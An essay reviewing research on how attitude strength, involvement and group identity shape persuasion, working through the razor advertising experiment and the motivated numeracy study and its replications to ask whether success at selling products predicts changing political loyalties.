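# Changing a Cheap Purchase and Changing a Political Belief: How the Two Kinds of Persuasion Differ

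## Weak and strong attitudes, and what it means to change them

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think or do through messages. Companies use it to sell products, parties use it to win votes, and psychologists have studied both for decades. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write an advertisement, or argue with a voter and adapt each reply to what the voter writes. It may seem natural to infer that because AI systems are getting better at selling things, they may soon be able to change people's political convictions.

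The inference from cheap purchases to political beliefs may be right, but it doesn't account for how the two cases differ. Someone who picks a different chocolate bar after seeing an advert gives up almost nothing, while someone who leaves the party they have supported for thirty years gives up a good deal, perhaps including some friends. Whether success in changing a purchase predicts success in changing party loyalty depends on what makes the party supporter hard to persuade, and psychologists have a fairly well-developed vocabulary for that.

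### What makes an attitude strong

An attitude is a person's overall favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a product, a policy or a candidate. Albarracin and Shavitt (2018), in *Attitudes and Attitude Change*, point out that researchers in marketing and in political behaviour both use this concept. Behaviour is no longer part of the definition, so researchers have to test how attitudes and behaviour are linked. A voter can like a candidate and still stay at home on election day. Albarracin and Shavitt also think people partly retrieve their attitudes from memory and partly construct them on the spot. People presumably do more constructing when asked about an unfamiliar brand of crisps than when asked about their own party.

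Attitude strength is the extent to which an attitude lasts, resists attack and guides behaviour. Two people can both rate a policy at 70 out of 100, yet one may forget about it within days while the other marches in support of it. The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty set out this definition in 1995. It describes what strong attitudes do, but not what makes them strong. To address that, they sorted the measurable features of attitudes into four categories, as Miller and Peterson (2004) report: aspects of the attitude itself, such as how extreme it is; the knowledge and associations around it in memory; the person's own beliefs about the attitude, such as how important it is; and the thinking that went into forming it. A later list by Lauren Howe and Krosnick, which Roberts (2017) summarises, includes knowledge, certainty, accessibility, ambivalence and elaboration, which is the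 amount of careful thought a person has given to the matter.

Researchers measure some of these features by asking people about them, including importance (how much a person cares about the attitude) and certainty (how sure they are of it). They can measure knowledge either by asking people how much they think they know or by having them write down what they know. Reaction-time tests can measure accessibility, which is how readily the attitude comes to mind. Self-reports and tests of the same feature sometimes agree poorly, though the 2023 review *Attitude Strength* concludes that both are useful.

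Moral conviction is a more recent addition, and may be the most interesting one for politics. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a person's belief that an attitude reflects their core sense of right and wrong. The standard survey item asks how far someone's feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", with answers from "not at all" to "very much". The researchers let respondents decide which issues are moral, because the same issue, such as abortion, can be a moral matter for one person and a practical preference for another. In a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies) covering 21 issues, people with stronger moral conviction were more likely to regard their position as an objective fact, with a correlation of 0.50. Skitka and colleagues also find that such attitudes are comparatively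 immune to pressure from authorities and peers, which makes endorsements less useful for changing them. They argue that moral conviction is distinct from importance and certainty. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that moralised attitudes were more stable over time when they pooled their studies, but the effect seemed to vary by topic.

Because of this variety, Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that "attitude strength" is only an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes. If so, an attitude might last for decades and still have little effect on what a person does. "Strong" is still a convenient shorthand, but measuring one feature of strength does not measure the others.

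Involvement is different from attitude strength, although people often confuse the two. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, define involvement as the motivation that arises when an attitude connects with a person's sense of self. They distinguish outcome-relevant involvement, where the result affects the person's own practical goals, from value-relevant involvement, where the issue touches their enduring values. They add a third kind, concern about the impression one makes on others. A person can be highly involved in an issue and still have a weak attitude toward it. For example, a student who hears that her university may introduce a new exam has good reason to care about the outcome, but she may not have a settled opinion of the plan.

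*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, describes two experiments in which strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones among people with a practical stake in the issue. In the first experiment, this held only for people who said they knew little about the topic. The second varied how knowledgeable people were and found the same result. People can be persuaded by the quality of arguments or by simple cues such as a likeable source. A practical stake makes them attend to the quality of arguments, but it may do so mainly where their attitudes are still open to influence.

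### Commercial or political, weak or strong

The distinction between weak and strong attitudes is separate from the one between commercial and political attitudes. Both commercial and political attitudes can be weak or strong.

| | Commercial | Political |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak attitude** | A snack picked up at the till | An obscure regulation |
| **Strong attitude** | A brand someone is devoted to | A party loyalty |

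Consumers can hold strong attitudes too, and Rucker (2014) applies the concepts of attitude strength and certainty to them. Somebody who has owned one make of motorcycle for twenty years may defend it against criticism much as a partisan defends a party. Products can also become moral issues. Skitka and colleagues note that smoking has gone from a matter of taste to an increasingly moral question over the past half-century or so.

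The inference about AI goes from the snack to the party loyalty, which differ in the table both in whether they are political and in how strong the attitude is. Suppose an AI system sold snacks very well but failed to shift party loyalties. Nobody could tell from those two results whether politics or attitude strength was the obstacle. A better comparison would change only one of the two. For example, comparing the snack with the obscure regulation would hold attitude strength fixed.

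Many political attitudes are weak. The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 published an analysis of interviews with the same American voters about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. If each respondent either had a fixed view or answered at random, this would imply that only about 30% had a fixed view.

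Converse had another reason to suspect that some answers were random. If opinions evolve gradually, an answer from two years ago should predict today's answer better than one from four years ago, but in his data the older answer predicted just as well. The pattern was clearest on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. A model with only two groups, people whose opinions never changed and people who answered at random, fitted the answers to that question almost exactly. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it.

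Badly worded questions could also produce unstable answers, but Converse found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers to the same questions. Party identification was far more stable than any policy opinion he measured, which is odd if people choose parties for their policies. The data are American and more than sixty years old, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other electorates. Still, they are a reason for caution about headlines saying that a message "changed political views". On a topic like housing finance, people may have had little opinion to change. A barely held opinion can still matter, since a vote in a referendum counts equally however little thought lies behind it.

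### A model of belief change

A simple piece of arithmetic shows why strength makes such a difference. The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people combine what they already think with what they hear by taking a weighted average:

new view = (w0 × old view + w1 × message) / (w0 + w1)

Here w0 is the weight of the person's existing view and w1 is the weight they give to the message. Suppose a person at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 hears a message in favor of 80, and w1 is 1. If w0 is also 1, the person moves 25 points, to 55. If w0 is 19, the person ends up at (19 × 30 + 80) / 20 = 32.5, a move of only 2.5 points.

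*Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) sets out a version of this based on Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for revising a belief in light of evidence. Each weight measures certainty (technically, one divided by the variance). A voter who has followed a politician for years has a confident estimate of that politician's honesty, so one more rumour should shift it very little, while a thorough and credible investigation should shift it a lot. A strong view can therefore be hard to change without anyone having reasoned badly, but enough evidence can still change it. In the example above, nineteen messages of the same kind would bring the stubborn listener to 55 as well, provided that each added fresh evidence rather than repeating the same talking point.

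A less flattering explanation of resistance is that partisans shrink unwelcome evidence before they average it with their prior view. Gerber and Green model this too. Suppose 0 means that a politician's record is neutral, and a report puts their corruption at 50. A fair-minded supporter whose prior view of 0 has nine times the weight of the report moves to 5. A biased supporter whose prior view has only the same weight as the report reads the 50 as a 10 and also moves to 5. An experimenter who observes only the shift can't tell whether a supporter is fair-minded or biased.

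Gerber and Green conclude that many studies presented as evidence of biased learning are consistent with the unbiased model, and that presidential approval ratings over time show little bias. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, disagrees. He used repeated interviews with the same people to isolate the effect of party loyalty within a Bayesian model, and found that loyalty pervasively affects how citizens perceive political events, including ones with an objective answer. Bullock (2007) argues that Bayes' rule is a poor standard of rationality because it can accommodate partisan bias and lasting disagreement. Resistance to a message is therefore not enough to show that someone is irrational, though some people may well be protecting their group's beliefs (which psychologists call identity-protective cognition).

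People may discount a message whose position is very far from their own, so arguing for a larger change can produce a smaller one. *Attitude Strength* also notes evidence that some techniques work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. In one experiment on gun control, the more people's views were based on morality, the more they resisted a one-sided message. But when the message also granted a good point to their side, the people with the most morally based views were the most open to it. Openness is not itself a change of mind, but the more open participants also became more favourable to the message's position.

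### Three targets, and how to measure a hit

"Changing someone's mind" can mean at least three things. A persuader may aim to change a belief, which in Gerber and Green's sense is a person's assessment of how likely a factual statement is to be true. The persuader may instead want a single act, such as a purchase, a signature or a vote, or a lasting loyalty, which is an attitude strong enough to survive counter-arguments and guide behaviour for years. A shopper might believe that a razor shaves more closely, buy one packet, or buy the same make for the next decade. A voter might believe that unemployment has fallen, vote for the government once, or come to identify as a supporter of the governing party.

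Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour can each change without the others. A loyal Democrat can accept that the economy did badly under a Democratic president and still vote for the party because she cares more about equality than growth. A discount can sell a packet of razors to someone whose opinion of the brand hasn't changed, and a reminder about polling day can bring out a voter who had already made up his mind. Getting people to act on views they already hold, as the reminder does, is called mobilisation. Evidence that a message changes one of the three is therefore weak evidence that it changes another, and a persuader who needs only a single act may not need to change beliefs or attitudes.

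To find out whether a message worked, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They usually assign people at random to a treatment group, which receives the message, or a control group, which receives nothing or something irrelevant. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is an estimate of the message's effect. Simply comparing people's views before and after the message can mislead, because news in the meantime may also have changed them.

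Suppose 54% of the treatment group choose a brand, against 50% of the control group. The estimated effect is the difference, 4 percentage points, because most of those who chose the brand would have chosen it anyway. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 10,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. Researchers also use "points" for a different quantity, the average shift on a scale from 0 to 100. An average shift of 4 points could mean that everyone moved by 4, or that one person in ten moved by 40 and the rest did not move.

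To compare studies that use different scales, researchers calculate d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Albarracin and Shavitt put the typical effect of a message or programme on attitudes at about d = 0.22, which they class as small. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be 5.5 points. About 59% of the treated group would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. The studies behind this estimate deal largely with health, safety and relations between ethnic groups, so it is at best a rough guide to how much a message could change party loyalty.

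It also matters when researchers measure attitudes. Albarracin and Shavitt cite a meta-analysis of programmes to reduce risky sexual behaviour, in which the effect on attitudes was about d = 0.26 whether researchers measured it straight away or after a delay. Many experiments measure attitudes only straight away. That may be good enough for studying a purchase at the till, but it provides almost no evidence that a loyalty has changed, because loyalties are by definition lasting.

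## The disposable razor experiment: what persuades people who care little and people who care a lot

Disposable razors are cheap, and few people have strong feelings about them. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) used an invented razor brand, Edge, to test whether an advertisement works differently on people who have a reason to care about the product. Nobody had heard of Edge, so the advertisement didn't have to overcome an existing attitude toward it.

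### The experiment

At the University of Missouri, 160 undergraduates read a booklet of twelve magazine advertisements at their own pace. Ten of the advertisements were real, and the sixth in the booklet was for the Edge razor. The researchers varied how involved the students were, how good the arguments for the razor were, and who endorsed it. They assigned 20 students at random to each of the eight combinations.

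To raise involvement, the researchers told half of the students that they could choose a brand of disposable razor as a free gift, and that Edge would soon be test-marketed in their city. The other students expected to choose a toothpaste, and read that Edge would be tested only on the East Coast. This is a mild form of outcome-relevant involvement, because students who are about to pick a razor have a practical reason to find out whether Edge is any good, but won't lose much if they choose badly.

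The strong advertisement gave five reasons to buy the razor, including a coating that eliminated nicks and a test in which Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak advertisement also gave five, including that the razor floats in water, comes in various colours, and gave no more nicks or cuts than the competition. The endorsers were either two famous athletes or average-looking people from Bakersfield, California. In preliminary tests, most people considered the endorsers' fame irrelevant to the merits of a razor. The students still liked the athletes more, rating them 6.06 on an 11-point scale against 3.64 for the people from Bakersfield.

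Afterwards the students rated Edge on scales from −4 to +4. The average ratings were:

| | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **Low involvement, ordinary endorsers** | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| **Low involvement, celebrities** | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| **High involvement, ordinary endorsers** | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| **High involvement, celebrities** | −1.36 | 1.80 |

Strong arguments raised the rating by about 0.9 points among uninvolved students and about 3.1 points among involved ones, averaged over the two kinds of endorser. Celebrity endorsers raised it by about 1.1 points among uninvolved students and lowered it by about 0.2 points among involved ones, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

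The uninvolved students responded about equally to celebrities and arguments, so the summary people sometimes give, "uninvolved people respond to celebrities and involved people respond to arguments", leaves out part of the result. Involvement also made the weak advertisement backfire, so an advertiser with no good arguments for a product may be better off with an inattentive audience.

The students also rated how likely they were to buy Edge the next time they needed a razor, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.23 after strong arguments and 1.68 after weak ones, and the gap was again larger among involved students. The celebrities made no detectable difference. A score of 2 meant "I might or might not buy it", so even strong arguments left the average student close to undecided. Petty and colleagues report no data on purchases.

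The correlation between attitudes and intentions was 0.59 among involved students and 0.36 among uninvolved ones. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but if it's real, attitudes toward Edge predicted intentions better among involved students than among uninvolved ones. What students remembered of the advertisement didn't predict their attitudes or intentions. Among uninvolved students, the celebrities reduced the share who could pick out the brand name from a list from 85% to 70%, perhaps because the students were looking at the athletes.

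### The elaboration likelihood model

The experiment tested the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of when people think carefully about a message and what happens when they don't. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but can't examine every message. When the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform, one person might consult a tax lawyer and recalculate their taxes, while another simply trusts the Secretary.

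How much a person elaborates depends on motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the person has a stake in the issue, feels responsible for the decision, or enjoys thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on things like knowledge, distraction and how clearly the message is written. Careful thought requires both motivation and ability, so a tax lawyer who doesn't care about the reform and a worried taxpayer who can't follow it may both end up trusting the Secretary.

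Elaboration ranges from giving the arguments no thought to examining each one closely. The model's two routes to persuasion describe what typically happens toward either end. On the central route, where elaboration is high, people judge the proposal by weighing the arguments. On the peripheral route, where it is low, they rely on cues such as a likeable source or the number of arguments. As elaboration falls, people rely more on cues and less on the quality of the arguments.

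The peripheral route can still involve some thinking. Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One works out the answers from what she knows about the subject. The other hasn't studied, so he reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer and that he has already put "c" twice. He may be thinking quite hard, but about exams in general rather than the question.

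A feature of a message that serves as a cue in one case can have a different role in another. In an earlier experiment with a shampoo advertisement, attractive endorsers were equally persuasive whether or not the students were involved. The researchers had expected them to matter less to involved students, and suggested afterwards that the endorsers' hair may have served as evidence that the shampoo worked. A source can also affect how much people think, since moderately involved people may use what they know about it to decide whether the message is worth reading closely.

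This flexibility makes the model harder to refute, because a researcher can usually find a role that fits the result after the fact. So it matters that the razor study established in advance that fame was irrelevant to a razor's quality.

Even careful thought may be biased. A couple choosing their first mortgage want the best deal and don't mind which bank offers it, so they have little reason to favour one bank's arguments. Parents deciding whether their child is a delinquent would much prefer the answer to be no. They may think just as hard as the couple but look for reasons to believe what they want, which is called motivated reasoning.

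The model also predicts that attitudes formed through the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and are a better guide to behaviour. People who have worked through the arguments have repeatedly connected them with what they already know, so the attitude comes to mind easily and they can defend it with reasons. They may also be more confident in it because they remember thinking about it. The razor study tests this prediction poorly because the students gave their ratings in the same session. Its only relevant evidence is the correlations between attitudes and intentions.

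Repetition may make up for some of the weakness of the peripheral route. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that constant reminders, such as repeated advertisements or political posters, may be enough to make people buy a product or vote for a candidate. People may then have more reason to think about what they hear next, so a purchase or vote that took little thought could later lead to a well-considered attitude.

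### Learning from television without involvement

Herbert Krugman, a market researcher, had earlier proposed that persuasion may not need to change attitudes first. In *The Impact of Television Advertising* (1965), he tried to explain why television advertising seemed to sell products although few viewers felt persuaded by it. He noticed that people remember commercials much as they remember nonsense syllables. They recall the first and last in a series best and soon forget them all without repetition.

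He concluded that viewers were learning without involvement, meaning that they made few connections between the commercial and their own lives. They don't argue with the commercial because they have nothing to defend. With enough repetition, a different feature of the product comes to mind first. For example, viewers who used to think of a brand mainly as reliable may come to think of it mainly as modern, without considering it any less reliable. An attitude questionnaire may not detect this change. The effect appears when viewers have to choose a product in the shop, and their attitude may change after the purchase.

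Petty and colleagues consider their results inconsistent with this account. If uninvolved people change their behaviour before their attitudes, an experiment should find effects on behaviour more easily than effects on attitudes. Among the uninvolved students, the researchers found an effect on attitudes and none on intentions. I think this is a weak test, because Krugman's theory is about repeated television commercials and real purchases, whereas the students saw one printed advertisement, once, and only stated an intention.

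Krugman doubted that advertising agencies would be much use "even in a medium-hot presidential campaign", because their skills suited audiences with low involvement. But he thought many people might care as little about a political topic, such as the United Nations, as about a household product. He also wondered whether some public campaigns had seemed to fail because researchers looked only for changes in attitudes, or because the campaigns never asked anyone to do anything.

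### The car buyer and the partisan

Someone choosing a car and someone committed to a political party are both highly involved, and both may spend an evening reading about their choice. To compare persuasion about products with persuasion about politics, we need to know whether they are involved in the same sense. Johnson and Eagly pooled 38 studies to find out whether different kinds of involvement have different effects. In the table below, a positive d means a message persuaded more involved people more than less involved people, and a negative d means it persuaded them less.

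| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome-relevant involvement** | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| **Value-relevant involvement** | −0.28 | −0.58 |

As in the razor study, a practical stake made people more responsive to strong arguments and less responsive to weak ones. People whose values were at stake were harder to persuade than others with either kind of argument, although the difference was smaller when the arguments were strong.

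The car buyer can use a good argument for a rival car, because he wants a good car and doesn't much mind which one it is. The partisan wants his own party to be right, so a good argument for a rival party is a problem for him. Some partisans also have practical stakes. A farmer whose party proposes to cut farm subsidies has both kinds of involvement, and we can't tell from the averages in the table which would influence him more.

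The two sets of studies also differ in other ways. Most of the studies of value-relevant involvement compared people who already differed in how much they cared, and 13 of the 15 used social policy issues. Of the 20 studies of outcome-relevant involvement, 16 used college issues, and 11 of those concerned the same proposal, a comprehensive exam for students. Participants generally knew much less about the college issues. Johnson and Eagly acknowledge that differences in knowledge or in the type of issue might explain part of the result. They also suspect that a practical stake has its usual effect mainly when people are forming an attitude, not when they are changing one. If so, the razor study is a poor guide to changing any settled attitude, even one about razors.

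Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that there was no need to distinguish two kinds of involvement. In their view, personal relevance makes people think more, whether it comes from values or from practical stakes. People whose values are at stake tend to have firmer opinions and more knowledge to defend them with, and this biases their thinking.

Both sides would expect a committed partisan to resist, but they might disagree about a partisan facing an unfamiliar issue. If resistance comes from prior opinions and knowledge, this partisan may weigh the arguments much as the car buyer does. If it comes from the issue's link with values, they may resist as soon as someone points out that link.

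### How well the model holds up

A common objection to the model is that it defines a strong argument by its effect. Researchers typically test arguments on a group of people and call a message strong if it produces mostly favourable thoughts, so it is unsurprising that strong arguments persuade people who think about them.

But the model's main prediction is that the effect of argument strength changes with involvement. Pretesting the arguments can't guarantee that offering a free razor will widen the gap between strong and weak ones from 0.9 points to 3.1. Johnson and Eagly also asked 182 other students to rate arguments from the studies they pooled, and the ratings agreed with the researchers' labels. The objection does expose a practical limitation, because the model doesn't explain what makes an argument strong, so anyone who wants to persuade partisans has to find that out by trial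 and error.

The razor study also provides little direct evidence that involved students thought more, which is the key step in the explanation. When asked to list the thoughts they'd had while looking at the advertisement, students listed only 1.18 thoughts about the product on average, and involvement made no difference. Petty and colleagues plausibly suggest that the measure would have been more sensitive if they had asked immediately after the Edge advertisement.

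Other psychologists doubt that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) propose a single process in which people treat both cues and arguments as evidence. On this view, the important difference is how much effort the evidence takes to process. Readers can recognise a famous face at a glance, but they have to read five claims about a razor. An argument that is short and simple enough might therefore persuade uninvolved people too. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, prefers a model based on Daniel Kahneman's work on attention, in which mental capacity expands with the demands of a task, so people may be able to process arguments and cues together. The involved students in the razor study recognised and liked the athletes as much as the others did, so they had noticed them.

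More seriously, the results depended on who ran the experiments. Johnson and Eagly separated the studies of outcome-relevant involvement by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates from those by other researchers. In the first set of studies, involvement had an effect of 0.56 with strong arguments and −0.58 with weak ones. In the second, the effects were 0.14 and 0.01, and neither was clearly different from zero. The strength of the arguments didn't explain the gap. Petty, Cacioppo and their associates may have been better at making people feel involved, or less inclined to publish weak results.

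Two other studies offer some support for the model. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable source. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the source's likeability made no difference to them. Verplanken (1989), in *Involvement and Need for Cognition as Moderators of Beliefs-Attitude-Intention Consistency*, surveyed 2,439 Dutch residents about nuclear and coal power. For both energy sources, the link between attitudes and intentions depended on how involved people were. The survey extends one part of the model to a real policy issue, but it can't establish that involvement caused the difference.

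In 2016, a large replication project called Many Labs 3 tested a related prediction, that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to the quality of arguments. It did not find the effect. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) replied that the project's procedure differed from the original in ways that would weaken the effect, for instance by using shorter messages. They randomly assigned people to that procedure or one they considered better, and found the effect only with the latter.

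The Many Labs team then repeated this comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. They found the effect with the improved procedure, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found, and they could not confirm that the improved procedure worked better than their own. So the prediction may well be true, but the effect is probably small. None of these studies repeated the razor experiment.

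### From razors to party loyalty

Suppose a company refines its advertising on millions of cheap purchases and then uses the same technique on partisans. The model's prediction depends on how the technique persuades. If it mostly finds appealing cues, such as likeable faces, it should lose much of its force when people think hard about the issue. In the razor study, having just a free razor at stake was enough to make the celebrities' effect on students' attitudes disappear.

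If the technique can find strong arguments, it should work well on the car buyer and less well on the partisan, who will be looking for flaws. It would also have to identify which considerations matter to partisans, because evidence that a razor shaves closely doesn't help in finding an argument that a loyal party supporter would accept. Petty and Cacioppo point out that what counts as an argument varies even among buyers of the same product. Older smokers may want to know how much tar a cigarette contains, while teenage smokers may care more about the brand's image.

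Partisans don't think hard about every issue, though. A party supporter with no opinion on an obscure regulation may respond to a likeable source much as an uninvolved student responded to the athletes. The resulting attitude would probably fade without reminders, but it might last long enough for the supporter to sign a petition. To change the supporter's party loyalty, a persuader would have to get them to think through unwelcome arguments and find them convincing. The model allows for such a change and predicts that it would last, but it doesn't specify how good the arguments would have to be.

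## The skin cream and gun law experiment: how group identity affects reasoning

Party supporters who reject a good argument may not understand it, or may understand it but not want it to be true. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tried to find out which is more common by giving people the same table of numbers with different labels. The study, first circulated as a working paper in 2013, became some of the best-known evidence that people reason to defend their political group. Its most striking finding has mostly failed to replicate, although a more modest one has replicated better.

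### The same numbers about a cream and a law

The participants were 1,111 American adults recruited by the polling firm YouGov. Some of them read that medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes by comparing patients who used it for two weeks with patients who didn't. They then saw these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
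| **Did not use the cream** | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't.

It's tempting to answer that the cream works. Among the people who used it, 223 got better and only 75 got worse. More people also got better with the cream than without it, 223 against 107. But the first comparison ignores the fact that rashes often clear up on their own, and the second ignores the fact that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it. The right comparison is between the shares who got better:

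With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 = 74.8%

Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 = 83.6%

The recovery rate was 8.8 percentage points lower for people who used the cream than for those who didn't. At the others' rate, about 249 cream users would have got better instead of 223. People have had far more practice with whole numbers than with fractions, and *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* describes comparing only the numbers who got better, 223 and 107, as a common error.

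A second group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream helped. The other two groups saw tables that counted the cities where crime had gone up or down, with one row for cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and another for cities that hadn't. In one version the ban was associated with less crime, and in the other with more. Each participant saw only one of the four tables.

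The researchers also tested participants' numeracy, their ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and placed them on a scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. If people disagree about political facts because they don't understand the evidence, numerate people should read the gun table correctly whether or not they like the answer, and the gap between the parties should shrink as numeracy rises. But if people disagree because they are protecting their group's beliefs, numeracy might not narrow the gap and could even widen it.

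### Who got the answer wrong

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than they would have done by guessing at random. With the skin cream, only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly, but 75% of the most numerate tenth did. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well.

With the gun law, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly. Liberal Democrats did better when the table showed that the ban went with less crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it showed that the ban went with more crime. The next table gives the researchers' estimates of how much numeracy helped, measured as the percentage-point difference in the chance of a correct answer between someone who got seven numeracy questions right and someone who got three right.

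| | Ban went with less crime | Ban went with more crime |
|---|---|---|
| **Liberal Democrats** | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| **Conservative Republicans** | 3 (±16) | 21 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped only when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it went against them. Among highly numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points.

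Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. Suppose a numerate Republican glances at the table and thinks the gun ban increased crime. She likes this answer, so she stops there, even if it is wrong. If her first impression is that the ban reduced crime, she looks again, works out the percentages and finds that the correct answer favours her side. A less numerate Republican might dislike that first impression just as much but be unable to see what is wrong with it. This difference between numerate and less numerate partisans also counts against the idea that participants simply ticked their party's answer without looking at the numbers. If they had, both groups would have done equally well whenever the correct answer suited them.

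The evidence that numeracy widened the gap was never very strong, though. The estimated increase of 20 points has a margin of error of 16 points, so it could be as small as 4. Only about 110 participants were in the top tenth for numeracy, and they were split among four tables and both political camps.

Unexpectedly, people in the middle of the political scale with average numeracy were about 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed more crime under the ban. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected such a ban to fail. If so, expectations can affect how people read a table even when party loyalty isn't involved.

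### Why it might pay to agree with your friends

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they also want to see themselves as objective. They search their memory for facts that support the conclusion they want and apply convenient standards of evidence, but they reach that conclusion only if they can make a reasonable case for it.

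In the classic experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The students thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. The researchers had varied which method went with which result, so the students weren't just preferring the better method. Afterwards, both groups said their views had become more extreme.

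In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge looked more closely at how this happens. People who read arguments about gun control and affirmative action spent longer on the ones they disagreed with, and used the time to think of objections. When they could choose what to read, they mostly chose arguments from their own side. These biases were stronger among people who knew a lot about politics, and Kahan and colleagues later made a similar claim about numeracy.

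Kahan and colleagues believe that identity-protective cognition, in which people defend their group's beliefs, affects very few factual questions. For example, Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. People have a reason to protect a belief only once they treat it as a sign of belonging to one side.

Kahan and colleagues argue that when that has happened, conforming to the group can be rational for the individual. Suppose a man's friends all belong to the same hunting club, and the right gun law would be worth $10,000 to him. If his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the law, being right about gun laws is worth a tenth of a cent to him. But if he starts telling people at the club that handgun bans reduce crime, he may lose friends, and perhaps customers too. He is better off reading the evidence the way his friends do. If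 everyone does this, the country may well end up with worse laws, but he can't prevent that by changing his own mind.

The calculation changes if he cares about strangers. If the right law were worth $10,000 to each of 300 million people, his one in ten million chance of deciding the matter would be worth $300,000 to the country. The argument also doesn't explain why he has to believe what his friends believe. They can only hear what he says, so he could accept the evidence privately and keep quiet. Perhaps a view is easier to defend convincingly when you hold it, or pretending is unpleasant.

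If Kahan and colleagues are right, though, better evidence is the wrong thing to offer the man, because it doesn't make it any easier for him to disagree with his friends. For the same reason, they expect that better science teaching won't resolve these conflicts. They recommend trying to stop answers to factual questions from becoming signs of group membership.

### Replications

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, used similar tables and found motivated reasoning in general, but no sign that numeracy made it worse. They reported this as a failure to replicate the effect. Kahan objected, and *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reproduces the emails that followed. Ballarini and Sloman at first conceded that their study differed from the original in important ways, but Sloman later said he stood by the report.

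Kahan had a good case. Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, points out that the new study had only 66 participants, all of them students and 1% of them conservative. Sloman argued that the study made up for its small sample by giving each participant several tables instead of one. More tables per person help show how the same people respond to different problems, but as Brandt explains, they don't help much in comparing numerate people with less numerate ones, or liberals with conservatives.

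Larger studies followed. For *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson and colleagues (2021) published their study plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Later papers describe the outcome differently. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, say that a preregistered replication found no support for the claim that numeracy makes motivated reasoning worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count Persson and colleagues' study among three with mixed results. They also list six failed replications and one successful one, from Australia.

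Stagnaro and colleagues then ran what is probably the best test so far. Kahan had argued that a replication needs a large sample of typical Americans, so they used 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the country. One of the original researchers agreed the panel was suitable. Each participant saw the original numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

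People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them about equally whether or not it did. On gun control, the pattern was if anything the reverse of the original. The less numerate half were 19 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited them. For the more numerate half, the difference was only about 2 points and could easily be due to chance.

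The size or makeup of the sample is unlikely to explain this. But the study asked people for their position on the issue before they saw the table, which may have changed how they read it, and American politics changed between 2013 and 2022. Still, the claim that numerate people are more biased now looks doubtful. The finding that partisans read tables in their own favour has more support, although Maguire and colleagues didn't find it either. They gave 1,500 Americans similar tables about face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans made about the same mistakes.

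### Party loyalty or prior beliefs

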